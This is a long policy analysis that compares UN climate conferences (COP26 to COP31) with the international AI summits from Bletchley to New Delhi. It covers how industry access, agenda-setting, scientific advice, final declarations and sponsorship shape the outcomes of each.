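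This is a good argument for hearing from the companies, but it doesn't settle who should speak for them or when. A chief executive may know less about a safety test than the researcher who designed it. A roundtable with national leaders is also a poor place to examine technical evidence, since the leaders usually can't challenge it. The session's prestige seems to serve other purposes, such as attracting investment and press coverage.

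Admitting a company to a summit also does not ensure that it will share what it knows. Exxon's scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s onwards, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science for years. AI companies have similar reasons to be selective about disclosing bad test results. Governments can rely less on what companies disclose by building their own expertise, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself. But the institute has relied largely on companies agreeing to give it access, so excluding them entirely from summits could leave governments with less information.

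A middle course is to treat the companies as witnesses, much as a parliamentary committee does:

1. The host publishes the questions that governments want answered.
2. Companies reply in writing, and the host publishes the replies with genuine trade secrets removed.
3. Their technical staff take questions from all the delegations, alongside independent experts who can dispute the answers.
4. The company staff leave before governments begin drafting.

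This gives companies a narrower role than attending the core group's meetings as observers, which the Oxford memo suggests they might do, because an observer could stay for the whole discussion. It also leaves a public record of the industry's requests, which outsiders could later compare with the final declaration.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, has worked in a similar way for decades. Its technical panels, which include many industry experts, assess whether substitutes for harmful chemicals are ready to use. Panel members disclose their interests, and governments make the decisions. However, some chemical companies expected to profit from selling the substitutes. An AI summit might lack that advantage, because AI companies may see less to gain from a limit on what they can build.

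Voluntary company promises need separate treatment, because a company will naturally negotiate the wording of a promise it is going to sign. The host can keep those talks separate from the talks on the governments' declaration, so that a company can't offer its signature in return for softer language in the declaration.

The witness model has drawbacks for the host. Some chief executives might stay away if they don't get to meet leaders, and a host that wants a large signing ceremony would find that hard to accept. Companies could also keep lobbying governments at home before the summit, where the host's rules don't apply.

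Governments could also undermine the rule by including company staff in their own delegations. To work, the rule would have to apply to anyone the company employs or pays as an outside consultant, whatever badge they hold and whoever invited them. A rule like Estrada's before COP1, which was based on badges, wouldn't have kept out the 31 people from flagged organisations who were on official delegations at COP31.

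## Setting the agenda

Company representatives at a conference can only influence discussion of the topics on its agenda. A COP has two agendas. Governments negotiate from a formal agenda, which they must adopt together. The Presidency also runs its own programme of themed days, pledges and events, which other governments don't have to approve. AI summits have only the host's programme.

### The formal agenda of a COP

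Under draft rule 9, the secretariat prepares the provisional agenda in agreement with the President, who isn't necessarily from the host country. UNFCCC's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2021) records that Britain, the incoming Presidency, consulted governments before COP26, but that the outgoing COP25 Presidency agreed to the draft.

The draft agenda must also include some items whether or not the President likes them. The draft rules in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) require items that arise from the treaty, items left over from the previous session, and anything a Party proposes before the secretariat sends out the draft agenda. Later proposals go into a supplementary version. Campaign groups and trade associations can't propose items under UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), which reserves that right for governments, so an industry that wants to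 raise a subject needs a friendly government to propose it.

Proposing an item is much easier than getting it adopted. The COP adopts its agenda by consensus, so one determined government can keep a new item off. If governments can't agree, the President usually holds the item "in abeyance", which means the COP adopts the rest of the agenda and starts work while the President consults on the disputed item. If the consultations fail, the President can suggest dropping the item or trying again next year.

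Some items stay in abeyance for many years. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed allowing voting in 2011, and UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026) for COP31 still lists the proposal as "held in abeyance". Carbon Brief says that such long-standing proposals are always ignored.

None of the 20 items on that COP31 agenda mentions fossil fuels. One covers "response measures", the economic side effects of climate policy, a subject that Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters have pressed since the 1990s. The members of the Paris Agreement meet alongside the COP and have a separate agenda, which includes a work programme on cutting emissions. Fossil fuels entered the COP28 negotiations through the global stocktake, a review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The first was due in 2023, so the UAE had to hold it whether or not it wanted to discuss fossil fuels.

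### How trade measures stayed off the agenda

Five days before COP29 opened in Baku, China proposed a new agenda item on behalf of itself, Brazil, India and South Africa. It concerned developed countries' climate measures that restrict trade, which the four countries said made climate action more expensive (NUS Centre for International Law, 2024). The best-known example is the EU's carbon border levy, a charge on imports such as steel and cement.

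Heads of delegation were still at the venue at 3 a.m. on the opening day. The first plenary stopped after an hour, and consultations on the agenda took up most of the day. In the evening the President, Mukhtar Babayev, proposed adopting the COP agenda without the items that governments had asked to add. He promised that his team would consult on several of those items, including trade measures, and governments accepted the proposal.

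According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2024* (2024), most of the delay came instead from a dispute over where to place a dialogue on the agenda. COP28 had set up the dialogue to follow up the stocktake, whose results included the call to move away from fossil fuels. The decision mentioned the dialogue in its section on finance, so the Arab Group, the African Group and others said that it was about finance. The EU, small island states and the least developed countries wanted it to cover all the results. The compromise kept it under finance and added a footnote stating that its place on the agenda didn't prejudge its scope. Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that such arguments "frame and scope" the negotiations that follow. This one was partly about whether governments would keep discussing fossil fuels.

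The trade item has failed to get onto the agenda at every COP from COP28 to COP31. Each time, the Presidency said that governments could discuss it elsewhere. This has brought its supporters a dialogue on trade at the mid-year sessions in Bonn. But draft rule 16 carries forward only items that were on the agenda, so supporters of an item that never got on have to propose it again each year.

Moving a subject into the Presidency's own consultations also gives the host more control over it. Before COP30, governments proposed eight additional agenda items, and the Brazilian Presidency moved four of them into joint consultations (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 November 2025* (2025)). The conference started on time, and the consultations began that afternoon and were open to observers. Three days later, the Arab and African Groups complained that Brazil had lumped the four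 subjects together, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 November 2025* (2025). A host with a commercial interest in one of the subjects could use the same control to sideline it.

The trade dispute shows no sign of that, or of companies deciding the result. Governments were protecting their own policies. The EU, whose border levy was an obvious target, argued at COP30 that some of these discussions belonged at the World Trade Organization.

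### What the UAE added at COP28

A COP host has much more control over its own programme. The COP28 Presidency's *The UAE Consensus Presidential Action Agenda* credits the Presidency with introducing two themes to the climate agenda: health, and "relief, recovery and peace". The Presidency also held the first official themed day on trade and, alongside the leaders' summit, a forum for over 1,300 businesses and philanthropies. It issued 11 pledges and declarations in all, according to its *The UAE Consensus Foreword*.

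Several of these contained little or nothing about replacing fossil fuels. Marina Romanello, a health researcher at University College London, welcomed the health declaration but told Carbon Brief that its omission of a fossil fuel phase-out was very concerning. A charter for oil and gas companies covered emissions from their operations but not those from burning the fuel they sell. Marie Cosquer of the Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that "all this flurry of engagements" was diverting attention from the negotiations.

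The programme probably didn't distract the negotiators much. Carbon Brief reports that the number of countries backing a fossil fuel phase-out rose from 106 before COP28 to at least 127 during the talks. One of the pledges, to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030, also matched a goal in the text that governments later adopted. The programme may have had more effect on press coverage, but Cosquer's remark is only one campaigner's impression. Comparing the daily coverage of the pledges and the negotiations would provide better evidence.

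Turkey and Australia split the work at COP31, which at least meant that the team promoting the pledges wasn't also drafting the negotiating texts. The COP31 Presidency had promised in a letter before the conference that the action agenda would reinforce the talks.

### From Safety to Action to Impact

The host of each AI summit has chosen the themes, and other governments have no right to propose agenda items. Severe risks have taken up a shrinking share of the themes.

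| Summit | Themes | Place of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | misuse of frontier AI; loss of control over it | main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | safety, innovation, inclusivity | one theme of three |
| Paris, 2025 | public interest AI, future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, global governance | part of "trust in AI" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | seven tracks, including science and human capital | mainly one track, "Safe and Trusted AI" |

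Britain kept the scope of the first summit narrow. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names two concerns: people using AI for harm such as biological or cyber-attacks, and advanced systems escaping human control. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and existing bodies such as the OECD. The discussion was a little broader in practice. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit's day one agenda revealed* (2023) lists election disruption, social trust and global inequality among the opening day's topics.

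AI companies were involved from the start of formal preparations, when the prime minister's two representatives began talks with other countries and frontier AI developers. Britain also held official workshops with three research institutions and with techUK, a technology trade association, and the technology secretary met civil society groups. Companies therefore had a chance to influence the summit's scope, but this does not show that they chose it, and the scope did put their own most advanced models under scrutiny.

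The Seoul summit continued the work on severe risks. According to Transformer, it secured commitments to develop both tests of what models can do and risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer has to act.

France then prepared its summit more openly than Britain had. More than 800 people took part in working groups from summer 2024, and a steering committee included about 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Safety came under the theme "trust in AI", which was meant to strengthen the mechanisms for building trust based on scientific consensus (Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*). But being consulted didn't give participants the power to keep an item on the programme, and the follow-up to the companies' Seoul promises still dropped off it.

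According to Chatham House, by the New Delhi summit safety and security had to compete with promises to speed up AI and spread it more widely. Some of the people working on these subjects had moved to events outside the main programme, such as AI Safety Connect, and Alanoca and Okolo found that these fringe events were becoming more formal. Work on severe risks continued there, further from the leaders who could act on it.

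Copying the whole COP procedure would be a poor remedy. The agenda dispute in Baku continued for more than seven hours after the opening ceremony, and a delay that long would use up about half of a two-day summit. Requiring consensus would also let a single government keep severe risks off the agenda.

Because the COP decides by consensus, draft rule 16 keeps an unfinished item on the agenda unless everyone agrees to drop it. Chatterjee and Kung report that talks on the work programme for cutting emissions failed at COP31, and the rule moved them to the next session. An AI summit could adopt a version of this rule without the rest of the COP's procedure. Any promise with a deadline would get a session at the next summit, and the host could add any other sessions it liked.

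### The case for a wider agenda

Most governments at the larger summits have no frontier AI company to regulate, and many have more immediate worries. India, for example, has a large outsourcing industry that automation threatens. Some countries lack computing power, or have languages that the leading models handle badly. A summit about only the most advanced models would give their ministers little to do. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, published a defence of the Paris summit along these lines. It counted the shift from risk, the focus at Bletchley, to development and the public good as a success.

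The narrow agenda may also have suited the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the early summits' formal results dealt mainly with a small set of future risks and much less with labour, competition and children's safety. Competition rules could cost a large AI company more than a voluntary promise to test its models.

But a wider agenda doesn't necessarily help the people whose concerns it includes. AI Now gives the example of language. A session on linguistic diversity could support local alternatives to the big American models or help those models reach more customers. "Democratising" AI could mean challenging the companies that own most of the computing power, or only giving everyone access to a chatbot. Participants in a session on jobs might ask companies to disclose the layoffs they expect, or they might show employers how to automate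 faster.

The critics of Bletchley's narrow scope don't seem to have got what they wanted either. Alanoca and Okolo judge that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central to any summit and were fully sidelined by 2026. They describe both Paris and New Delhi as shifting from governance towards innovation and national AI champions. CSIS also lists innovation and investment among the main themes in Paris, alongside culture, the environment and inclusion.

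The wider agenda was legitimate, but it doesn't explain why the work on severe risks had to shrink. France had a week of events and India had hundreds of sessions, so both had room to follow up earlier promises. Britain's argument about existing bodies also applies here, because bias and misinformation already had other international forums in 2023, while severe risks had few places where leaders met regularly to discuss them.

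### Who organised the events in New Delhi

Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the 793 public events on the New Delhi programme in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). He found that central and state government bodies helped to organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%.

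| Organisers | Share | Approximate number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 40% | 317 |
| Multinationals and industry associations | 35% | 278 |
| Everyone else | 25% | 198 |

The last row assumes that the two main groups don't overlap. But a ministry and a company can easily organise a session together, and the result then depends on how the analyst classifies that session. Here, a campaigner did the classifying, and his industry group also includes start-ups, whose interests can differ a lot from those of the large AI companies.

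Gupta published his analysis the day before the summit opened, so it covers the planned programme. It also counts every event equally, although a leaders' plenary matters far more than a panel in a side room. Still, the government and industry shares are large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall picture. Roughly one event in three had an industry organiser, and the government had designed the programme to showcase Indian technology.

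His keyword analysis is weaker, and he calls it rough. Words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "bias" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. These findings aren't directly comparable, because the first covers the agenda in general and the second covers only a few prominent sessions. Speakers at a healthcare session could also discuss bias at length without the word appearing in the session's title.

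Alanoca and Okolo cite the Internet Freedom Foundation's mapping of the programme to support their own criticism, so their article doesn't independently confirm the figures. They add that the summit's only all-women panel, where speakers criticised corporate control of the debate, was held in a distant room in the last session of the last day. They also note that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Under draft rule 4 for COPs, governments should try to avoid dates that would make it difficult for many delegations to attend.

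### How science reaches the leaders

Climate conferences get most of their scientific advice from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Scientists write its reports, which run to thousands of pages. Government delegates then have to agree on every line of the summary for policymakers, while the scientists check that the changes fit the evidence.

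Because governments take part in approving the summary, those with something to lose can weaken it. In 2014, for instance, governments removed charts from one summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. But taking part in the approval also makes it harder for each government to disown the findings later.

Governments can still fight over how a COP responds to the science. At COP24 in 2018, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let the conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments had requested. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that during COP29, a group of countries including Switzerland and Mexico objected that a draft on adaptation no longer referred to the best available science.

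The nearest AI equivalent is the International AI Safety Report. It grew out of Bletchley, where countries committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, according to the chair's statement from the UK government. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the writing. Countries nominate members of an advisory panel, but governments don't approve the text line by line, and the writers have the final say.

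The AI Safety Report comes out much faster than the IPCC's reports because governments don't have to approve it. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris and another before New Delhi, all within two years. The IPCC's last full round of reports took about eight. Speed matters more for AI, since a summary that took years to negotiate would describe outdated models. But governments can more easily ignore a report they haven't approved, and Chatham House notes that the United States didn't back the AI Safety Report.

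The report also has no guaranteed place at the summits. The first full edition appeared twelve days before the Paris summit. According to an opinion piece in Transformer, the organisers relegated it to a side event while company executives had the most prominent roles. France did hold a two-day science conference that week, but it ended four days before the leaders' session.

A COP host has some influence over how visible the science is. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, addressed the opening of COP30 by video, and at COP28 he sat beside the summit's President, Sultan Al Jaber, at the press conference where Al Jaber defended his remarks about a fossil fuel phase-out. Skea's presence probably helped Al Jaber, whose respect for science was in question. But a COP host can't rewrite an approved IPCC summary, and it can't remove the research item from the formal agenda without other governments' consent.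 An AI summit host can't change the wording of the AI Safety Report either, but it can decide on its own whether leaders hear about the findings.

Governments could fix this by agreeing that the report's chair will present its findings at every leaders' session, and that each government will publish a short written response explaining any disagreement with them. Governments would not approve the report line by line, so its writers would keep control of the text.

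## Agreeing the final text

If a host or chair with ties to an industry can influence a conference's outcome, the effect should be visible in the final text. Since 2021, six COPs with very different hosts have had to agree on what to say about fossil fuels. In the table, "adaptation finance" is money to help poorer countries cope with warming, and "loss and damage" is harm they can't adapt to.

| Conference | Host | Dependence on fossil fuels | Wording on fossil fuels | Main finance result |
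|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP26, 2021 | UK | low; shrinking oil and gas producer | "phasedown of unabated coal power" and an end to "inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" | call to double adaptation finance by 2025 |
| COP27, 2022 | Egypt | moderate; gas exporter | repeated COP26 | agreement to create a loss and damage fund |
| COP28, 2023 | UAE | very high; major oil exporter | "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" | fund opened, with about $700 million in first pledges |
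| COP29, 2024 | Azerbaijan | very high; oil and gas are about 90% of exports | none in the main decisions | at least $300 billion a year by 2035 |
| COP30, 2025 | Brazil | moderate; large oil producer with a broad economy | none in the main decision | call to triple adaptation finance by 2035 |
| COP31, 2026 | Turkey, with Australia leading the talks | Turkey burns coal but imports most of its oil and gas; Australia exports coal and gas | no cover decision | no new target |

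Accounts differ on which COP text first named fossil fuels. allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026), an analysis by two Melbourne academics, says the Dubai text was the first. MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a Reuters report, also counts the earlier Glasgow text as naming them. The Glasgow text covered only coal power and fossil fuel subsidies, whereas the Dubai text covered fossil fuels as a whole.

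The strength of the final wording on fossil fuels doesn't correspond to how much the host depends on the industry. The UAE and Azerbaijan depended on it most, but the UAE's summit agreed the strongest wording and Azerbaijan's agreed none. Britain depended on it much less, but had to weaken its text in the last minutes of COP26, when India, supported by China, insisted on a "phasedown" of coal power instead of a "phase-out".

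### The last week in Dubai

On 6 December 2023, about halfway through COP28, OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham Al Ghais, wrote to the cartel's members and their allies, urging them to "proactively reject" any text that targeted fossil fuels rather than emissions. Producers could keep selling oil under an emissions target if someone captured the carbon, but a target for fossil fuels would threaten their sales. The UAE belonged to OPEC at the time, so the government chairing the talks was among the recipients. The letter leaked within two days, and Spain's environment minister, Teresa Ribera, called it disgusting.

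On 11 December, the day before the conference was due to end, the Presidency published a draft that was much closer to OPEC's position. Earlier drafts had included options for phasing out fossil fuels. The new one listed actions that countries "could" take, including reducing the consumption and production of fossil fuels. The EU, the US and small island states objected. John Silk of the Marshall Islands said his people would not "go silently to our watery graves". The next day, the director-general of COP28, Majid Al Suwaidi, said the Presidency had published the draft to find out where each country's red lines were.

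After more than a day of further talks, the Presidency released a new text on the morning of 13 December containing the first call by any COP for a transition away from fossil fuels. Sultan Al Jaber declared it adopted within minutes of opening the session. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, speaking for the small island states, then told delegates that her group had not been in the room when he did so. They gave her a standing ovation, but the decision did not change.

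The text has several loopholes:

- It "calls on" countries to contribute to a global effort "in a nationally determined manner", so no country has a target of its own.
- The words "in energy systems" leave out oil and gas used as raw materials, for example in plastics.
- The next paragraph recognises a role for "transitional fuels", which most readers take to mean natural gas.
- Carbon capture is on the list of technologies that countries should speed up.
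- The only date attached to the transition is net zero emissions by 2050.

Even so, the result was a defeat for OPEC, because governments had targeted the fuels and not just the emissions. It harmed ADNOC, the host's own company, much less. Two days later The Guardian published an interview in which Al Jaber said ADNOC would keep investing in oil.

The draft of 11 December is the best evidence that the host tried to weaken the outcome. It is also consistent with Al Suwaidi's explanation, since a chair may well publish a text that he expects to fail. It is clearer that other governments forced the change, which they could do because the Presidency needed their consent. People usually blame the consensus rule for weak climate texts, but in Dubai it also gave the countries that wanted a stronger text some leverage over the host.

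### Failing to build on it

In Baku a year later, a Saudi official said the Arab Group would not accept any text targeting particular sectors, including fossil fuels. Governments couldn't agree on how to follow up the global stocktake, the review that had produced the Dubai call, so they postponed the decision.

The Guardian reported during COP29 that a Saudi official had made changes directly in a draft on just transitions, the effort to protect workers and communities as economies move off fossil fuels. Presidencies normally send drafts to every country at the same time, in a form they can't edit. If the report is right, the Azerbaijani Presidency gave one oil producer editing access that other countries didn't have. This evidence is more specific than most of the evidence against oil-producing hosts, but it concerns a side issue and doesn't show that Saudi edits changed the conference's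 main results.

Mukhtar Babayev also declared the finance goal of $300 billion a year adopted before India's delegate could speak. She then rejected it from the floor, but the decision stood. Developing countries were still calling the sum insufficient when COP30 opened, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025).

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, went to COP30 asking for a roadmap away from fossil fuels. Around 80 countries demanded a concrete plan, according to The Nightly's *COP 30*, a New York Times report, or 87 according to Covering Climate Now's *The “Petroleum Mafia” Versus COP31* (2026). An early draft included the roadmap as an option, but the Presidency removed it after what the University of Melbourne's *This year’s climate talks saw real progress* describes as fierce pushback from Russia, Saudi Arabia, India and many emerging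 economies. Many African and Asian countries sided with the oil producers because they thought the West, which had emitted the most, should pay first.

The EU had wanted the wording too, but on the final morning it agreed not to block a deal (CIBSE Journal's *COP30 compromise fails to curb fossil fuels*). Governments adopted a text called the Global Mutirão, after a Brazilian word for communal work. It set up a "cooperative, facilitative and voluntary initiative" to speed up climate action (quoted by Third World Network). The text did not mention fossil fuels. COP30 President André Corrêa do Lago offered to produce roadmaps on fossil fuels and deforestation outside the formal UN process, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belém*.

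### The Antalya Pact

The same dispute came back at COP31, and this time the EU did block the deal. The Presidency's first draft of the Antalya Pact explicitly mentioned the transition, but later versions did not, according to Global Issues' *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). The final version referred to the Dubai agreement without using the words "fossil fuels".

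Turkey and Australia instead offered a goal of raising electricity's share of the world's final energy use from about 23% to 35% by 2035. An electric car cuts oil use, but its electricity may still come from coal, and Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, notes that the final draft no longer tied the target to tripling renewable energy. The same draft called for billions of tonnes of carbon capture by 2035. A campaigner quoted in Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) said "fossil fuel interests" had inserted this, but she gave no evidence there of who had proposed it. Saudi Arabia's negotiator openly defended the technology, so a government may have asked for it without a company's help.

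Murat Kurum told the closing session on 22 November that nobody had got everything they wanted and that this was what consensus meant. Objections followed, and the Pact failed. This was the first COP since Copenhagen in 2009 not to agree its main political text.

About 130 countries backed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment, but The COP Observatory found that far fewer objected to the Pact on the floor. Carbon Brief counts at least 32, which could be the EU's 27 members and as few as five other countries. Many news reports nevertheless gave the impression that 130 countries had opposed the Pact. Most countries were ready to accept the text, often reluctantly, according to an Associated Press report that Inquisitr cites.

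Chatterjee and Kung go further and say that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's request. But their unnamed sources were describing a request to include the Brazilian roadmap, which is a bigger step than repeating what every government had accepted in Dubai. A country could easily have signed the letter and opposed the roadmap.

Each side also suspected the Presidency of favouring the other. Negotiators from five regions told Reuters that Saudi officials had regular access to the Presidency, while a small island state's promised meeting kept getting cancelled. Chatterjee and Kung report that several developing-country groups had gone days without a consultation and wondered whether only rich countries were getting one. The Presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. A published log of its meetings would have done much to settle the dispute.

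Many technical decisions did pass, including ones on adaptation, climate finance, technology and just transitions. Talks on renewing the work programme for cutting emissions failed for reasons related to the main dispute. *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Russia and the Arab Group rejected a paragraph linking the programme to the stocktake. They argued that it exceeded the programme's mandate, but the link would also have brought the Dubai call into the programme's discussions.

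On fossil fuels, Antalya's result was therefore not much worse than Belém's. Neither conference's main text mentioned them, and the Dubai call remains in force after both. The biggest difference was that the EU accepted this omission in 2025 but refused it in 2026. Because of that refusal, poorer countries also lost the draft's promise to triple adaptation finance. The promise had no baseline, and an earlier figure of $120 billion a year had already been removed, but the African Group had still been willing to support the text.

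### Why Dubai got more than the others

The Dubai conference agreed the strongest text on fossil fuels under Sultan Al Jaber, a serving oil executive, while the conference in Brazil, where a diplomat presided, couldn't agree one. A chair from the industry therefore doesn't always produce a weaker text. This doesn't show that Al Jaber helped, because Dubai differed from other conferences in several more ways.

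The consensus rule applied at all six conferences, so it can't explain the difference, but it does help explain why even the best text was so full of loopholes. Panama's environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, told Covering Climate Now that under this rule "all it takes is one idiot" to sink the process.

Oil producers could also have used their veto every year, and it is unclear why they didn't in Dubai. Perhaps the loopholes made the text acceptable, or perhaps none of them wanted to be blamed for wrecking a conference hosted by another Gulf state. If they were avoiding blame, the host's oil ties helped get the text agreed. Producers have resisted such wording since, but other countries also opposed it in Belém, and many of the opponents there were more worried about money.

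American policy is consistent with only part of the record. The Biden administration took part in the talks in Dubai, while the United States sent no delegation to Belém and stayed away from Antalya too. The think tank C2ES says Belém was the first absence since governments adopted the convention in 1992. But the Biden administration also took part in COP27, where the Egyptian Presidency left a phase-down of all fossil fuels out of its drafts even though India had proposed one and about 80 countries supported it.

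The timing of the stocktake is a better explanation. Governments had to assess their collective progress in 2023, and it would have been awkward to do so without mentioning the main cause of warming. No other conference in the table had that task. The next stocktake is due to finish in 2028. If governments again agree on strong wording, this time under a host with few ties to oil, the timing will look more important than the host.

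Divided leadership can only help to explain COP31. Baku and Belém each had a single President and still produced no wording on fossil fuels.

Six conferences are too few to separate this many explanations, particularly since Dubai had the stocktake, an oil executive as president and a cooperative American government all at once. Most plausibly, the stocktake created the opportunity and the loopholes persuaded the producers to accept the text. The host's ties to the oil industry probably affected trust in the process more than the wording.

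Drafts are better evidence of a host's influence than final texts. The Presidencies of COP28, COP30 and COP31 all removed strong wording from a draft when producers objected, and only one of the three Presidents worked for an oil company. COP28, in Dubai, was the only one of these conferences where any of that wording came back.

### What governments signed at the AI summits

At an AI summit, the host negotiates a declaration with the other governments. Each government then decides whether to sign, so none can be outvoted, but one that refuses cannot stop the others from going ahead. The declarations are not legally binding.

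| Declaration | Signatories | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | identify severe risks together, support shared research, meet again |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US | cooperate on safety research, innovation and inclusion |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | work on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
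| Paris, 2025 | about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the US or UK | promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI; study its effects on work and energy use |
| New Delhi, 2026 | more than 90, including the US and China | cooperate through voluntary initiatives on access, skills, science and trust |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Getting the US and China to sign it without weakening that warning was an achievement. But the declaration left each country to choose its own policies, and the only promise anyone could easily check was to meet again.

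The ministers' statement in Seoul set the most specific task of the five. Governments said they would work out the point at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody reduced them, and bring proposals to Paris. China took part in the meeting but didn't sign. It looks as if governments accepted fewer signatures in return for a more specific text, though China may have had other reasons for not signing.

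The Paris statement gave up substance and still didn't win everyone over. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and that the final version was identical to the draft. Britain complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. No small change of wording would have satisfied both governments, because Britain wanted more substance while the United States was suspicious of rules in general.

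The United States returned to sign the New Delhi declaration, which had about three times as many signatories as the ministers' statement in Seoul. The declaration commits them to little, since it supports "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI in words that governments can accept even if they disagree about almost everything else. It also contains no equivalent of the work on risk thresholds.

The AI texts generally became less specific about severe risks as more governments signed. Chatham House, writing while the New Delhi summit was under way, argued that such a crowded event couldn't produce meaningful governance and that smaller expert or regional meetings should develop solutions first. The record is consistent with that, but more changed than the number of countries. France and India cared less about severe risks than Britain did, and the United States had a new government by the time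 of the Paris summit. A small meeting in Paris with the same host and US government might have produced an equally weak statement.

It is harder still to tell whether companies influenced the wording. None of the declarations imposes a duty on companies, whose own promises are in separate documents. That suits an industry that wants to avoid regulation, but also governments that don't want to bind themselves. The hosts have published little about what companies asked for, so outsiders can't compare the requests with the declarations, as they can with OPEC's letter and the Dubai text.

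### Life without a veto

Like AI summit statements, most COP decisions don't bind anyone, and "calls on" is only a request. But a COP decision has the formal consent of every Party, including the reluctant ones, and it stands until the Parties replace it. Inquisitr reports that after the Pact failed, Chris Bowen pointed out that the Dubai call remained in force. A government that never signed the Paris AI statement can't be held to it in the same way.

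Because no government can veto the text of an AI summit, the host can finish on time and one hostile government can't remove all its substance. Refusals to sign are also public, as when the US and UK declined at the Paris AI summit. Observers of a COP often have to rely on anonymous diplomats to learn who removed a phrase.

The main difficulty is that some signatures matter far more than others. The United States has most of the world's advanced computing power, so a declaration on frontier AI without it has little practical effect, however many other countries sign. This gives the United States something close to a veto, though no rule grants one. A host that measures success by the number of signatories has a further reason to keep the text vague. Small states can only decline to sign at an AI summit, so they lose the leverage they had in Dubai, where the Presidency couldn't adopt a text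 over their open objection without a serious fight.

Climate diplomacy has been moving towards the approach used at AI summits. In April 2026, 57 countries met in Santa Marta, Colombia, to discuss the transition away from fossil fuels without needing Saudi Arabia's agreement. At least 75 countries backed a separate pledge on the electrification goal that failed in Antalya. Chatterjee and Kung's sources say that one developing country's negotiator suggested replacing the contested parts of the Pact with a declaration by the Presidency and keeping formal decisions for points everyone agreed on.

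The host of an AI summit could deliberately use the same division, offering a general declaration to every government present and a second text, with specific tasks and dates, to those willing to sign it. Seoul came fairly close to this with its two statements, although the larger group, made up of ministers, took on the more specific task. At least some of the countries where frontier AI companies are based would need to sign the second text, or its signatories would be making promises about models they can't inspect.

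Publishing the drafts would help with either text. If the host released each version with the changes that governments and companies had requested, readers could at least see why a final declaration was weak. Negotiators would probably move some bargaining into private calls, as they do at COPs. But a host that deleted a passage on severe risks would have to name the government that requested it or admit that the deletion was its own idea.

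## Handling sponsors, business deals and company pledges

Rules about drafting do little to limit what companies can offer the host. A company can pay part of the summit's costs, time an investment announcement to coincide with it, or sign a pledge that gives the host a success to report when governments can't agree.

### Sponsors

Host governments pay for most of a COP and often look for sponsors to share the cost. No UN rule governs which companies they accept, so standards have varied a lot.

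Poland hosted COP24 in the coal-mining city of Katowice in 2018 and had no climate test for sponsors. Its partners included JSW, the EU's largest producer of coking coal, and the power companies PGE and Tauron, which relied mostly on coal. The city's pavilion displayed coal and soap made from it. This made the conference easy to ridicule, but there is no good evidence that it changed the result. Governments adopted most of the Paris Agreement's rulebook at the conference.

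For COP26 in Glasgow, Britain wanted sponsors that planned to reach net zero emissions by 2050 and had credible short-term targets based on climate science. No oil company became a sponsor, although several had talked to officials about a role. Sponsors included Microsoft, Unilever and SSE, an energy company that built wind farms but also ran gas-fired power stations. Britain judged companies by their targets, so a large emitter with a good plan could qualify. The criteria applied only to sponsors, so fossil fuel lobbyists could still attend.

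Coca-Cola's sponsorship of COP27 showed another limit of such a test. Campaigners objected because the company regularly came top of their surveys of branded plastic litter, and nearly all plastic comes from fossil fuels. But Coca-Cola might well have passed the Glasgow test, because the Science Based Targets initiative, the best-known body that checks emissions targets, had approved its target for 2030. Two years after COP27, the company dropped a goal of selling a quarter of its drinks in reusable packaging by 2030, a change that a check at the time of sponsorship couldn't have detected.

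In New Delhi, some sponsors also helped shape the programme. Gupta writes that chambers of commerce served "both as sponsors and the intellectual architects" of the summit. He doesn't report what they paid or what they got in return, so it is unclear whether sponsorship bought them any influence. India wanted business at the summit and might have given the chambers the same role for free.

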